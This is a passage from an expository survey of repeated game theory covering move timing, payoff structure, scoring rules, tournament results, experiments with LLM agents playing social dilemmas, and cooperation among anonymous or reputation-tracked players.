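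If the firms choose simultaneously in every period, they can stay with the old standard forever. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium however patient they are. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) proves that sufficiently patient players cannot get stuck in this way if only one of them can change its choice in each period.

The proof begins with both firms using the new standard. Let v be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can give from there. The firm whose turn it is can keep the new standard, which earns it 2 in this period and leaves both firms on that standard, so its average future payoff is at least v. Therefore v ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δv, which simplifies to v ≥ 2. Since no firm can earn more than 2, both firms keep the new standard forever, at any δ.

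The same kind of inequality gave the bound of 1/4 in the heads-or-tails game, and it also depends on the players having identical payoffs. The next mover could punish a firm for keeping the new standard only by leaving the standard itself, and would lose as much as the firm it was punishing.

Now suppose one firm uses the new standard and the other, whose turn it is, uses the old one. The second firm switches, because it then gets 2 in every period from now on. Finally, suppose both use the old standard. If the firm whose turn it is switches to the new one, it earns 0 for one period, while the other is still on the old standard, and then 2 forever. This is worth 2δ on average, against 1 for staying, so the firm switches at once when δ is above 1/2. By the same argument, both firms pick the new standard in their first choice, which they make simultaneously in the model.

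Lagunoff and Matsui extended the result to any number of players and to games in which chances to move come at random times, as long as no two players can move at the same moment.

The result seems to contradict the folk theorem, but only for an unusual class of games. Lagunoff and Matsui discuss a 1995 theorem by Prajit Dutta, which implies that the folk theorem also holds when players take turns, provided their payoffs can vary separately (the full-dimensionality condition). When players take turns, this condition matters even with two players. The donation game meets it, and so does almost any game made by slightly changing the standards game, such as by paying the first firm 0.01 when it alone uses the new standard. After such a change, firms that are patient enough can again get stuck earning about 1 each.

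*Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?* (Matsui and Lagunoff, 2001) argues that this depends on the order in which one takes limits. Dutta's theorem fixes the game and makes the players more and more patient. Matsui and Lagunoff instead fix a discount factor close to 1 and look at games near the pure coordination game. In every game close enough to it, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives payoffs near the best ones. So if the bonus is 0.01, the firms are still bound to do well at some discount factors, but may not be at others closer to 1.

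The relevant limit depends on the case. Real players have a fixed degree of patience, which favours the reply, but the result then covers only games whose payoffs differ by less than an amount that depends on that patience.

Impatience can also prevent coordination. Below δ = 1/2 in the standards game, no firm will give up 1 now to get 2 later, so firms keep the old standard. In *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, Ambrus and Ishii (2015) studied players who can change their choice only at random moments. They found a range of games with a unique long-run outcome at intermediate patience, even when payoffs can vary separately. When players are very patient and their strategies depend only on the others' current choices, play in two-player games always ends at the best outcome if that outcome is also risk-dominant, meaning that each player would choose it when the other is equally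 likely to do either. The new standard is risk-dominant because it earns 1 on average against a partner equally likely to choose either standard, while the old one earns 0.5.

### What the later mover sees

In Ghidoni and Suetens's version of the prisoner's dilemma, letting the second mover see the first move leaves the threshold unchanged but removes a risk. In the simultaneous donation game with δ = 1/2, a player who cooperates against a grim-trigger partner earns 4 in total and would earn 3 by always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the cooperator loses 1 and would get 0 by always defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 50% likely to be using grim trigger. A second mover who sees the first move doesn't have to guess whether the partner cooperated, and a first mover who understands this can expect cooperation in return.

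An experiment tested the idea with 540 participants in Valencia, who each played 50 repeated games with random partners. After each round the game continued with probability δ, which was 0.5 or 0.75. Mutual defection paid 25, the temptation payoff was 50, the sucker's payoff was 12, and the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. Cooperation was not an equilibrium in one of the six combinations, a reward of 32 with δ = 0.5.

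When incentives to cooperate were intermediate, cooperation was about 40 percentage points higher with visible sequential moves than with simultaneous ones. In both games, it was close to zero when incentives were very weak and close to 100% when they were very strong. The threshold cannot predict the difference between the games because it is the same in both, but the guess a player has to make about the partner predicts it well.

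Letting players see earlier moves doesn't always raise contributions. In one of the two parameterizations of a public goods experiment, Gächter found that total contributions were lower when players moved sequentially than when they moved simultaneously. A first mover can contribute little and leave the second to make up the difference. Second movers were willing to punish first movers who did this, so the outcome was less extreme than theory predicts.

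### Hidden order

If the later mover can't see the earlier move, standard theory treats the game as simultaneous, so formal models can represent simultaneous moves as hidden sequential ones. But knowing who moved first can change how people play. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others, pairs had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, and each player preferred a different one. When the players knew that one of them had moved first, they tended to settle on the first mover's preferred outcome, even though the second mover hadn't seen the choice.

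That might happen only because "the first mover gets to choose" is a convenient rule for picking between two outcomes. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) tested games including one where the rule gives no guidance. In this weak-link game, three players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7, and a player's payoff depends on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Everyone does best if all choose 7, which pays $1.30 each, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

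Weber and colleagues found that moving in sequence without seeing earlier moves changed behaviour in the weak-link game and in a bargaining game, "but not substantially". Effort in the weak-link game was about one level higher when players knew they were moving one after another. They explain the effect by virtual observability, the idea that people reason as if later players could see earlier moves.

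*Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* (Li, 2007) attributed the difference to repetition. Weber and colleagues kept the same three people in each group, with the same person always moving first, and showed them the results after each round. The first mover could therefore choose high effort in one round as a costly signal of what to expect in the next. Li repeated the experiment with fixed groups in Shanghai and again found effort about one level higher. The result was the same when players were only labelled "first", "second" and "last" and chose simultaneously. But when Li reshuffled the groups every round, average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

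The reshuffled test had only nine participants, and Li compared it with fixed groups, so the collapse may come from playing with changing partners. Li avoided this second problem in another experiment by reshuffling partners in both conditions. The 42 participants played a two-player version and chose the safe option 79% of the time with hidden order and 77% with simultaneous moves. So in a fixed group, order can matter by marking one player as the leader, and the signal reaches the other players through the visible history.

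Participants in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) played each game once and got no feedback, so signalling can't explain the results. One game was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 4 to 8. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus a penalty for the other. A player always gains by undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. When players moved in sequence but the second couldn't see the first's claim, first movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. In that condition, 37% of first movers claimed 4, compared with 15% of second movers.

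If first movers had reasoned as if their claims were visible, they would have claimed 8, since the second player would then undercut them only slightly. Their claims shifted in the opposite direction. In a trust game, where one player invests and the other decides how much to return, hidden order made no difference. Order can therefore affect people even when it gives them no information, but the effect is modest and no current theory predicts its direction. An experimenter comparing simultaneous and sequential play should tell participants the same thing about order in both conditions, or vary it separately.

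### Continuous time

A game can also have no turns or rounds. In Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), pairs of participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time during a 60-second period, while payoffs accumulated continuously. The pairs were anonymous, and each session had 32 to 36 periods with a new random partner each time. For most of the four sets of prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%.

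When Friedman and Oprea divided a one-minute game into eight subperiods, with one simultaneous choice in each, cooperation was less than half as common as in continuous time. With a single choice for the whole minute, it was close to zero. They then varied the number of subperiods and found that cooperation rose almost linearly as the subperiods got shorter. When the subperiods lasted one second, cooperation approached the continuous-time level.

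Shorter subperiods give a defector less time to profit before the partner responds. Even if the discount factor over a minute were 0.1, the discount factor over one second would be 0.96, far above the donation game's threshold of 1/3.

That argument needs a game with no known end, but these periods all ended after 60 seconds. As in the public goods experiments, purely self-interested players who know when the game ends should never cooperate. Shorter subperiods don't remove this problem, but they reduce how much a player loses by ignoring it. Suppose the donation game's payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation for the whole minute earns each player 2. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, a player does best by defecting only in the last subperiod. With eight subperiods, this earns 0.125 more than cooperating throughout, and with sixty it earns less than 0.02 more.

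## Payoffs: conflict, common interest and scoring

The payoff axis has two parts, how the players' payoffs relate and how the game awards them. The two are linked because a scoring rule can create conflict that isn't in the payoffs alone.

### Payoff classes

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 to the second if they don't. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same number, as when two shops compete for 100 customers. Subtracting 50 from each shop's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either shop's incentives, so game theorists usually treat the two classes as one.

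At the other extreme, all players in an identical-interest game receive the same payoff, as when the two firms choose between an old and a new technical standard. General-sum games have no restriction on their payoffs, but the term usually refers to games that mix conflict with common interest, such as the donation game.

The "non-zero-sum" option in the list by Lawlor and colleagues includes both identical-interest and mixed-interest games, so an agent that knows only that its game is non-zero-sum can't tell whether the other player ever has a reason to work against it.

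### Repetition and conflict

A player in matching pennies who picks heads or tails with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. Equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games is unexploitable in this way, as Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) note in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*.

The same protection works when the game repeats. Each player can guarantee an average of at least 0 by randomising in every round, whatever the history. Since the payoffs add to zero, one player can average more than 0 only if the other averages less, which the other can always prevent. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives both players 0, at any discount factor. If the stage game favours one player, then by the same argument each player averages their one-shot equilibrium payoff.

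Grim trigger works in the donation game because mutual defection is worse for both players than cooperation. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better or worse for both players than another, so they have nothing to promise or threaten each other with. That is why cooperation could not last in the donation game when c equalled b.

Repetition can still help a player whose opponent plays badly. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, the first player in matching pennies gains an average of 0.2 a round by always showing heads, but needs some rounds to notice the habit. The argument also assumes that both players know the payoffs. If only one does, that player's moves can reveal them to the other, so the number of rounds matters.

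Unlike a two-player zero-sum game, a repeated zero-sum game with three players can have more than one set of average equilibrium payoffs. Suppose each player names one of the others in every round. If two name each other, each takes 1 from the third, and otherwise all three get 0. Any two players can hold the third to −2 by naming each other, so everyone's minimax payoff is −2. No two players have equivalent payoffs, so the version of the folk theorem that Abreu and colleagues proved applies. Patient players can sustain an average of 0 each, or 0.9 for two of them and −1.8 for the third.

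Even with only two players, the donation game allows a wide range of average payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, one patient player can average almost 2.67 while the other gets almost nothing. The general upper limit is (b² − c²)/b, which falls to 0 as c rises to b.

### Splitting a game into two halves

Most games lie somewhere between pure conflict and pure common interest. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to locate them by splitting any two-player game into an identical-interest game and a zero-sum game. At each outcome, the common half gives both players the average of their two payoffs. The zero-sum half contains what is left over, which is half the difference between the payoffs, positive for one player and negative for the other. The donation game splits like this, with player A's payoff first:

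| Outcome | Payoffs | Common half | Zero-sum half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cooperates | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating gains a player 1 in the common half and loses 2 in the zero-sum half. The net loss of 1 is the cost c. In general the gain is (b − c)/2 and the loss is (b + c)/2, and the threshold c/b equals (loss − gain)/(loss + gain). Raising the cost while b stays at 3 moves the game step by step towards pure conflict:

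| Cost c | Gain in common half | Loss in zero-sum half | Threshold | Limit on one player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out a fair settlement between players who can sign contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, a total of $280 more. The best outcome in the common half is worth $340 to each vendor, and equilibrium play in the zero-sum half gives vendor 1 an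 advantage of $100, so the settlement is $440 and $240. The vendors reach it if vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

Repetition can achieve part of this without a contract. If the vendors take turns at the airport, they average $420 and $140, more than each earns when both are at the beach. If either breaks the arrangement, both go to the beach forever. A vendor gives up $60 (vendor 1) or $20 (vendor 2) on its day at the airport and gains five times as much the next day. The arrangement is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.2.

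The split depends on measuring both players' payoffs in the same currency. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) assumes this throughout. If a simulator counted player B's donation-game points in tenths, A would appear to gain 14.5 in the common half and lose 15.5 in the zero-sum half by cooperating, but neither player's incentives would change and the threshold would still be 1/3.

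### Sorting games by rank order

An older way to sort games ignores the size of the payoffs and keeps only their order. In a 2×2 game, which has two players with two moves each, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. According to Marris and colleagues, ignoring the labels on the moves leaves 144 games, and also ignoring which player is which leaves 78. Rapoport and Guyer used the list of 78 in 1966. In 2005, Robinson and Goforth arranged all 144 in a 12-by-12 grid, like a periodic table.

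In the grid of games described in *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010), neighbouring games differ by a swap of two payoffs next to each other in a player's ranking, such as the best and second best. The grid's layout partly follows how well the players' interests align. If the top two payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are swapped for both players, mutual cooperation becomes each one's favourite outcome and an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the bottom two are swapped instead, the result is the snowdrift game. Allowing ties between payoffs raises the number of games from 78 to 726, and the added games include the standards game and matching pennies.

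The rank order of payoffs is too coarse to describe repeated play. In every donation game, b is the best payoff, followed by b − c, 0 and −c, so all donation games fall under the same one of the 78 types. But their thresholds for sustaining cooperation range from just above 0 to just below 1.

### What one-shot analysis discards

Marris and colleagues keep more than the rank order of payoffs, but only what matters in a one-shot game. They prove that such a game's equilibria don't change if a player's payoff rises or falls by an amount that depends only on the others' moves. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change them either. In the donation game, whether a player receives b depends only on the partner's move, so b has no effect on the best one-shot move.

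Their normalisation removes the players' common interest in cooperating. For each move by the other player, it subtracts the average of the player's own two payoffs, then rescales the result to a standard size. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating and defecting pay 2 and 3 against a cooperator, and −1 and 0 against a defector. Both pairs become −0.5 and 0.5. Every donation game produces these numbers, whatever b and c are. In the normalised game, mutual cooperation pays each player −0.5 and mutual defection pays 0.5, so neither player would want to cooperate even if the game went on forever.

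The normalisation is sound for one-shot games, and it reduces a 2×2 game from eight numbers to two. Marris and colleagues recommend it for generating games to train and test equilibrium-finding software. But a repeated-game simulator that stored games this way would lose the ratio that determines whether cooperation can last.

A simulator can safely add a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiply them all by a positive constant. For example, grim trigger sustains cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the temptation, R the reward and P the punishment. Neither change affects this ratio.

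People also respond to the size of the payoffs. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah compared seven prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). The least cooperative game had a temptation of 50, a reward of 1, a punishment of −1 and a sucker's payoff of −50. This is the donation game with b = 51 and c = 49, with one point subtracted from every payoff, so its threshold is 0.96. Cooperating gains 1 in the game's common-interest half and loses 50 in its zero-sum half.

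### Scoring by points, margin or wins

If a player's score is their own points minus their partner's, cooperating in the donation game lowers it by 4, because the player gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3. Scoring by margin doubles the zero-sum half of the game and discards the common half. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) notes that the relative payoffs of any symmetric two-player game form a zero-sum game. Scoring by matches won has a similar effect, since one player's win is the other's loss. Under either rule, two players have no reason to cooperate, however long they play.

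Tit-for-tat does badly under these rules and well under others. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In the donation game, it falls 4 points behind only when the partner defects against its cooperation, and it regains those points when the partner next cooperates. It therefore ends every match either level or 4 points behind. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that it forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal in a class of infinitely repeated games that includes this one. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* finds that no partner can build an ever-growing lead over it in any symmetric 2×2 game. A partner can sometimes do so when players have more moves. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that a player copies their last move can win every round after the first.

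In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Fourteen programs, and one that moved at random, each played 200 rounds against every entry, including a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest total won. Tit-for-tat came first, averaging 504 points a match. Mutual cooperation in every round would have earned 600. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament with 63 entries.

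When Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the first tournament by matches won, tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, 12, had come eleventh on points. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that most entrants designed their programs to win matches, although the rules rewarded points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points (rank correlation −0.45).

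Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) found the same split between wins and points in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, after running a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Always defecting won about 162 of its 175 matches. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins, and the top scorer won only about 48 matches. Tit-for-tat won no matches and never finished first on points, so Axelrod's result also depended on which strategies entered.

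A strategy that never beats its partner can still win a tournament because it competes with the whole field. Suppose n players each play a separate donation game with every other player, and each wants to maximise the gap between their own total and the average of the others' totals. Cooperating costs a player 1 and raises the others' average by 3/(n − 1). Receiving a donation gains a player 3 and lowers the others' average by 1/(n − 1). Relative scoring therefore creates another donation game, with a cost of 1 + 3/(n − 1) and a benefit of 3 + 1/(n − 1). The threshold for cooperation, which is the cost divided by the benefit, is 1 with two players, 0.71 with three and 0.40 with fifteen, and it approaches 1/3 as the field grows. Relative scoring thus rules out cooperation when there are only two players, but makes it only slightly harder in a field the size of Axelrod's.

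### LLM agents across payoff classes

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran 1,224 ten-round 2×2 games between LLM agents. The games came from the 144 ordinal types, according to an earlier version by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023). They grouped the games into six families and measured each agent's score as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, scored as follows:

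| Family | Main feature | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Both players like the same outcome best | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays each player but hurts both | 0.87 |
| Unfair | One player can always win with correct play | 0.84 |
| Cyclic | Players can chase each other through the options | 0.81 |
| Biased | Players gain by matching but prefer different options | 0.80 |
| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second choice | 0.76 |

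These scores depend partly on the payoff tables. In a win-win game, both players can earn the maximum in every round. In the biased game that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, matching pays one player 10 and the other 7, so two players who take turns getting the 10 average 8.5 each, a score of 0.85. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 therefore overstates the loss of skill.

Against a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred and so matched only half the time, although it correctly predicted the alternation from round 5 onwards when asked. It coordinated better when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated again after the other player defected once, unless the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Its high scores in that family of games came mostly from defecting.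 The five models tested are now several generations old.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in games with many possible moves. In one, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. The contest for shares is constant-sum, but neither agent gets its bid back, so they have a common interest in both bidding less. In the one-shot equilibrium each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, but if each bid 0.1, each would earn 0.9.

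Agents prompted to maximise the current round's payoff settled at the equilibrium. When they were given ten rounds and told that lower bids would help everyone, they lowered their bids together and approached the best joint outcome. But that prompt also included advice to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can follow a cooperative strategy than that they can find one. With a long horizon and no such advice, they changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

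### The size of the numbers

Lawlor and colleagues also list the range of payoff values, which can be bounded or unbounded. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes nothing in theory, but it can matter to an agent that has to read the numbers. In *Toward General Mathematical Game Playing Agents*, Ashlock, Kim and Perez-Liebana evolved small programs that received only the scores from the previous round, not the moves. Some of the programs' decisions compared a score with a fixed cut-off, so the designers had to set the range of possible scores in advance, because payoffs outside that range would have made the cut-offs useless.

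These programs played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma followed, unannounced, by 150 rounds of a coordination game. Mutual cooperation paid 3 in the first game. The best outcome in the second also paid 3, but it required both players to choose the move that had been defection in the first. In 24 of 30 runs, the population learned to play that move throughout, which paid 1 in the first game and 3 in the second. Only three runs produced programs that detected the switch and changed their play.

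LLM agents can read payoffs of any size, but the size affects how they play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 and multiplied all four by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The grim-trigger threshold is 1/3 at every scale. The agents knew the game would last ten rounds, so purely self-interested players should defect in every round at every scale. Each of five models played against itself in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates over the ten scales.

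| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models often moved in opposite directions as the payoffs grew, so the average over all five varied by only 15 percentage points. Most of the effect is lost in the average, and a study that used a single payoff scale would have missed it entirely.

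Scale also changed how the agents responded to instructions. The prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales Claude and Gemini did the opposite, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish.

Han and colleagues don't know why the scale of the payoffs matters. The largest shifts came with small payoffs, which fits the possibility that models process fractions differently from whole numbers. The rest of the prompt, including a story about a criminal interrogation, stayed the same as the penalties changed, so its influence relative to the numbers may have varied. The models may also have learned from human writing that people behave differently when the stakes are high. Han and colleagues suggest also testing models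 with the outcomes described only by rank, without numbers.

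## Identity: what players know about each other

Lawlor and colleagues list three options for identity: known, unknown and irrelevant. The first two describe what players know, while "irrelevant" describes payoffs that depend only on how many players chose each action, not on who chose it. A designer can let players recognise a past partner without letting them know a partner's type, or the reverse. A customer may recognise the shopkeeper who served them last week without knowing whether the shopkeeper is honest, while a licence on the wall is evidence about a shopkeeper the customer has never met.

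### Payoffs that depend only on numbers

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines a game as symmetric if the payoffs don't depend on which player has which label. The public goods game and the Minority Game are both symmetric. Software can use this symmetry to store smaller payoff tables. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes games between two teams of three agents, where each agent has three actions, and records only how many agents on each team chose each action. That gives 10 possibilities per team rather than 27, so the payoff table is 10 by 10 instead of 27 by 27.

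Identity can affect how people play even when each player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others chose each action. In a three-player Minority Game, players who choose sides at random each have a 1/4 chance of winning by being alone on their side. If they can tell each other apart and share a plan, they can take turns being alone, and each then wins 1/3 of the time. Similarly, players in a public goods game can work out their payoffs from the number of contributors, but they can't single out a defector unless they also see who contributed. A simulator that stores only the number of contributors can't represent games in which players single out defectors.

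### Recognising a past partner

Suppose N players play the donation game, and a random draw pairs them anew in each round. They recognise each other but see only their own matches, and each punishes only a person who has cheated them. A player who defects gains c once. The victim then defects against that player forever, which costs the cheat b − c whenever they meet, and they meet in a fraction 1/(N − 1) of later rounds. Cooperation holds when

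δ(b − c) / ((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this simplifies to δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N + 1). The threshold is 1/3 for two players, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. If δ is the chance of another round, a game at the hundred-player threshold lasts about 50 rounds on average.

If there is a public record of everyone's moves and all players refuse to cooperate with a cheat, the cheat loses b − c in every later round. N then drops out of the formula, and the threshold returns to c/b, or 1/3, the same as with a permanent partner. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) proves that this threshold also applies when players alternate between giving and receiving and no pair ever meets twice.

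### Contagion among strangers

With full anonymity, players cannot recognise a cheat or look up anyone's record. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can still sustain cooperation in some games when each player knows only their own experience. Each player cooperates until they see a defection in one of their own matches, then defects against everybody forever. Defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the player who started it.

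This is an equilibrium only if no player gains by starting the contagion. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) reduces this condition to one number, the contact rate, which is the share of rounds in which a defector can expect to meet a cooperator, with later rounds discounted by δ. In the donation game a defector earns b from each cooperator and nothing from anyone else, so cooperation holds when b times the contact rate is no more than b − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the contact rate must be 2/3 or less.

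The four-player case can be worked out by hand. The defector meets a cooperator in the first round, so there are then two defectors. While there are only two defectors, each round has a 1/3 chance that they meet each other, which leaves their number unchanged, and a 2/3 chance that each meets a cooperator, after which everyone defects. The contact rate is (1 − δ)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ), which falls to 2/3 at a δ of about 0.54. The same method gives the third column below.

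| Players | Victims punish only their own cheat | Contagion | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Players must be more patient in larger populations because the number of defectors can at most double each round. Among 100 players, contagion takes at least seven rounds to reach everyone, and the first defector keeps finding cooperators to exploit until then. Contagion still requires less patience than personal punishment, even though the players know less, because the whole population eventually punishes.

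The players must also be willing to spread the contagion. Someone who meets a defector in the first round knows that only two players are infected so far. Cooperating with the next partner lowers the player's payoff by 1 but slows the spread, which is worth more to a more patient player. In the donation game with four players, defecting is still the better choice at every δ. With ten players, Camera and Gioffré's condition for punishing holds only up to a δ of about 0.96, so players can be too patient for this equilibrium.

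Kandori solved this by considering games in which a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. Camera and Gioffré show that punishment is worthwhile at any δ if this loss is at least N − 2 times the gain from mutual cooperation. For ten players in this example, the loss would have to be at least 16, but in the donation game it is 1.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for such payoffs by making the punishment milder. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains the construction. After every round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperation. The designer sets the chance of this return so that a player in a fully cooperative population is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An infected player then strictly prefers to defect, because defecting adds less to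 the contagion when others are already spreading it. With ten players and δ = 0.99, the punishment continues after each round with probability 0.68/0.99, or about 0.69.

Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. The players treat the rounds as ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on forming the first and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on the second, and they punish a defection only within the game where it happened. With δ = 0.99, the discount factor from one round of a game to its next is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which is in the range where ten players are willing both to cooperate and to punish.

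Under Kandori's rule, one accidental defection permanently ends cooperation because contagion never stops. Among ten players, defection spreads to everyone in fewer than five rounds on average. Ellison's amnesty restores cooperation. Without an amnesty, Pei notes, cooperation eventually breaks down, but average payoffs stay close to those of full cooperation if mistakes are rare enough.

Contagion also depends on a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma, that defecting gives an immediate gain whatever the partner does. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) studies sellers who choose high or low effort and buyers who choose an expensive or a cheap product without seeing the effort. The expensive product gives a buyer 2 if the seller chose high effort and −1 if the seller chose low effort, while the cheap one gives 1 and 0. If one of ten sellers chooses low effort in the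 first round, the buyer who met that seller expects 1.7 from buying the expensive product next time and 0.9 from the cheap one. Punishing sellers by buying the cheap product would lower her payoff at once and spread the contagion, so she doesn't do it.

Their remedy is to delay the punishment. Buyers who meet a cheating seller carry on as usual for a fixed number of rounds, and then all start punishing at the same time. By then a seller who cheated from the start has probably cheated every buyer, so each buyer expects the others to punish too, which makes punishing the best response. The method works for a wide class of games if the players are patient and the population isn't too small.

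### Reputation and new names

Most communities have something between a full public record and no record at all. In 1998 Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple summary, the image score, which rises when a player helps somebody and falls when they refuse. Players then help those with good scores.

This creates a problem when the recipient has a bad score. Suppose a single refusal ruins a player's score for good. Refusing to help a cheat raises a player's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 2 in every later round, so the player prefers to help whenever 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3. Cooperation requires the same condition, so players patient enough to cooperate will also help cheats, and the threat to refuse them isn't credible. Zhu and colleagues describe later reputation rules that avoid this by also considering the recipient's reputation, so that helping a cheat can count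 against the helper. Kandori's second, more general result is that patient players can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each player carries a label that the community updates systematically.

A label is only useful if its owner can't throw it away. If newcomers to the donation game are treated like established players, a player can cheat in every round, change names each time, and earn 3 a round instead of 2. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose newcomers have to cooperate in their first round with a partner who defects. A cheat who changes names then gains 1 now but earns −1 instead of 2 in the next round, so cheating gains nothing overall when 3δ ≥ 1, which again gives a threshold of 1/3.

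Honest newcomers lose 3 on arrival and their partners gain 1, so each arrival lowers the community's total payoff by 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members have finite lives, can change names and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Van Deursen's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* covers two remedies, charging for names and having players commit to a single identifier.

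### Fixed partners and strangers in the laboratory

In theory, strangers can cooperate, but people don't always manage it. In an experiment John Duffy and Jack Ochs published in 2009, participants played indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with one partner throughout a game or with a random partner in each round. Cooperation became the norm among fixed pairs as they gained experience, but not among randomly matched players.

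Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, also in 2009, found more cooperation in anonymous groups of only four, and some ways of monitoring and punishing others raised it further. Their participants preferred to punish particular people, whereas contagion requires them to punish everyone they meet. With four players, the patience thresholds for the two kinds of punishment are close (0.54 and 0.60), so punishing selectively makes cooperation only slightly harder to sustain. In a population of 100, selective punishment needs far more patience, and it is impossible if players can't recognize each other.

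### Hidden types

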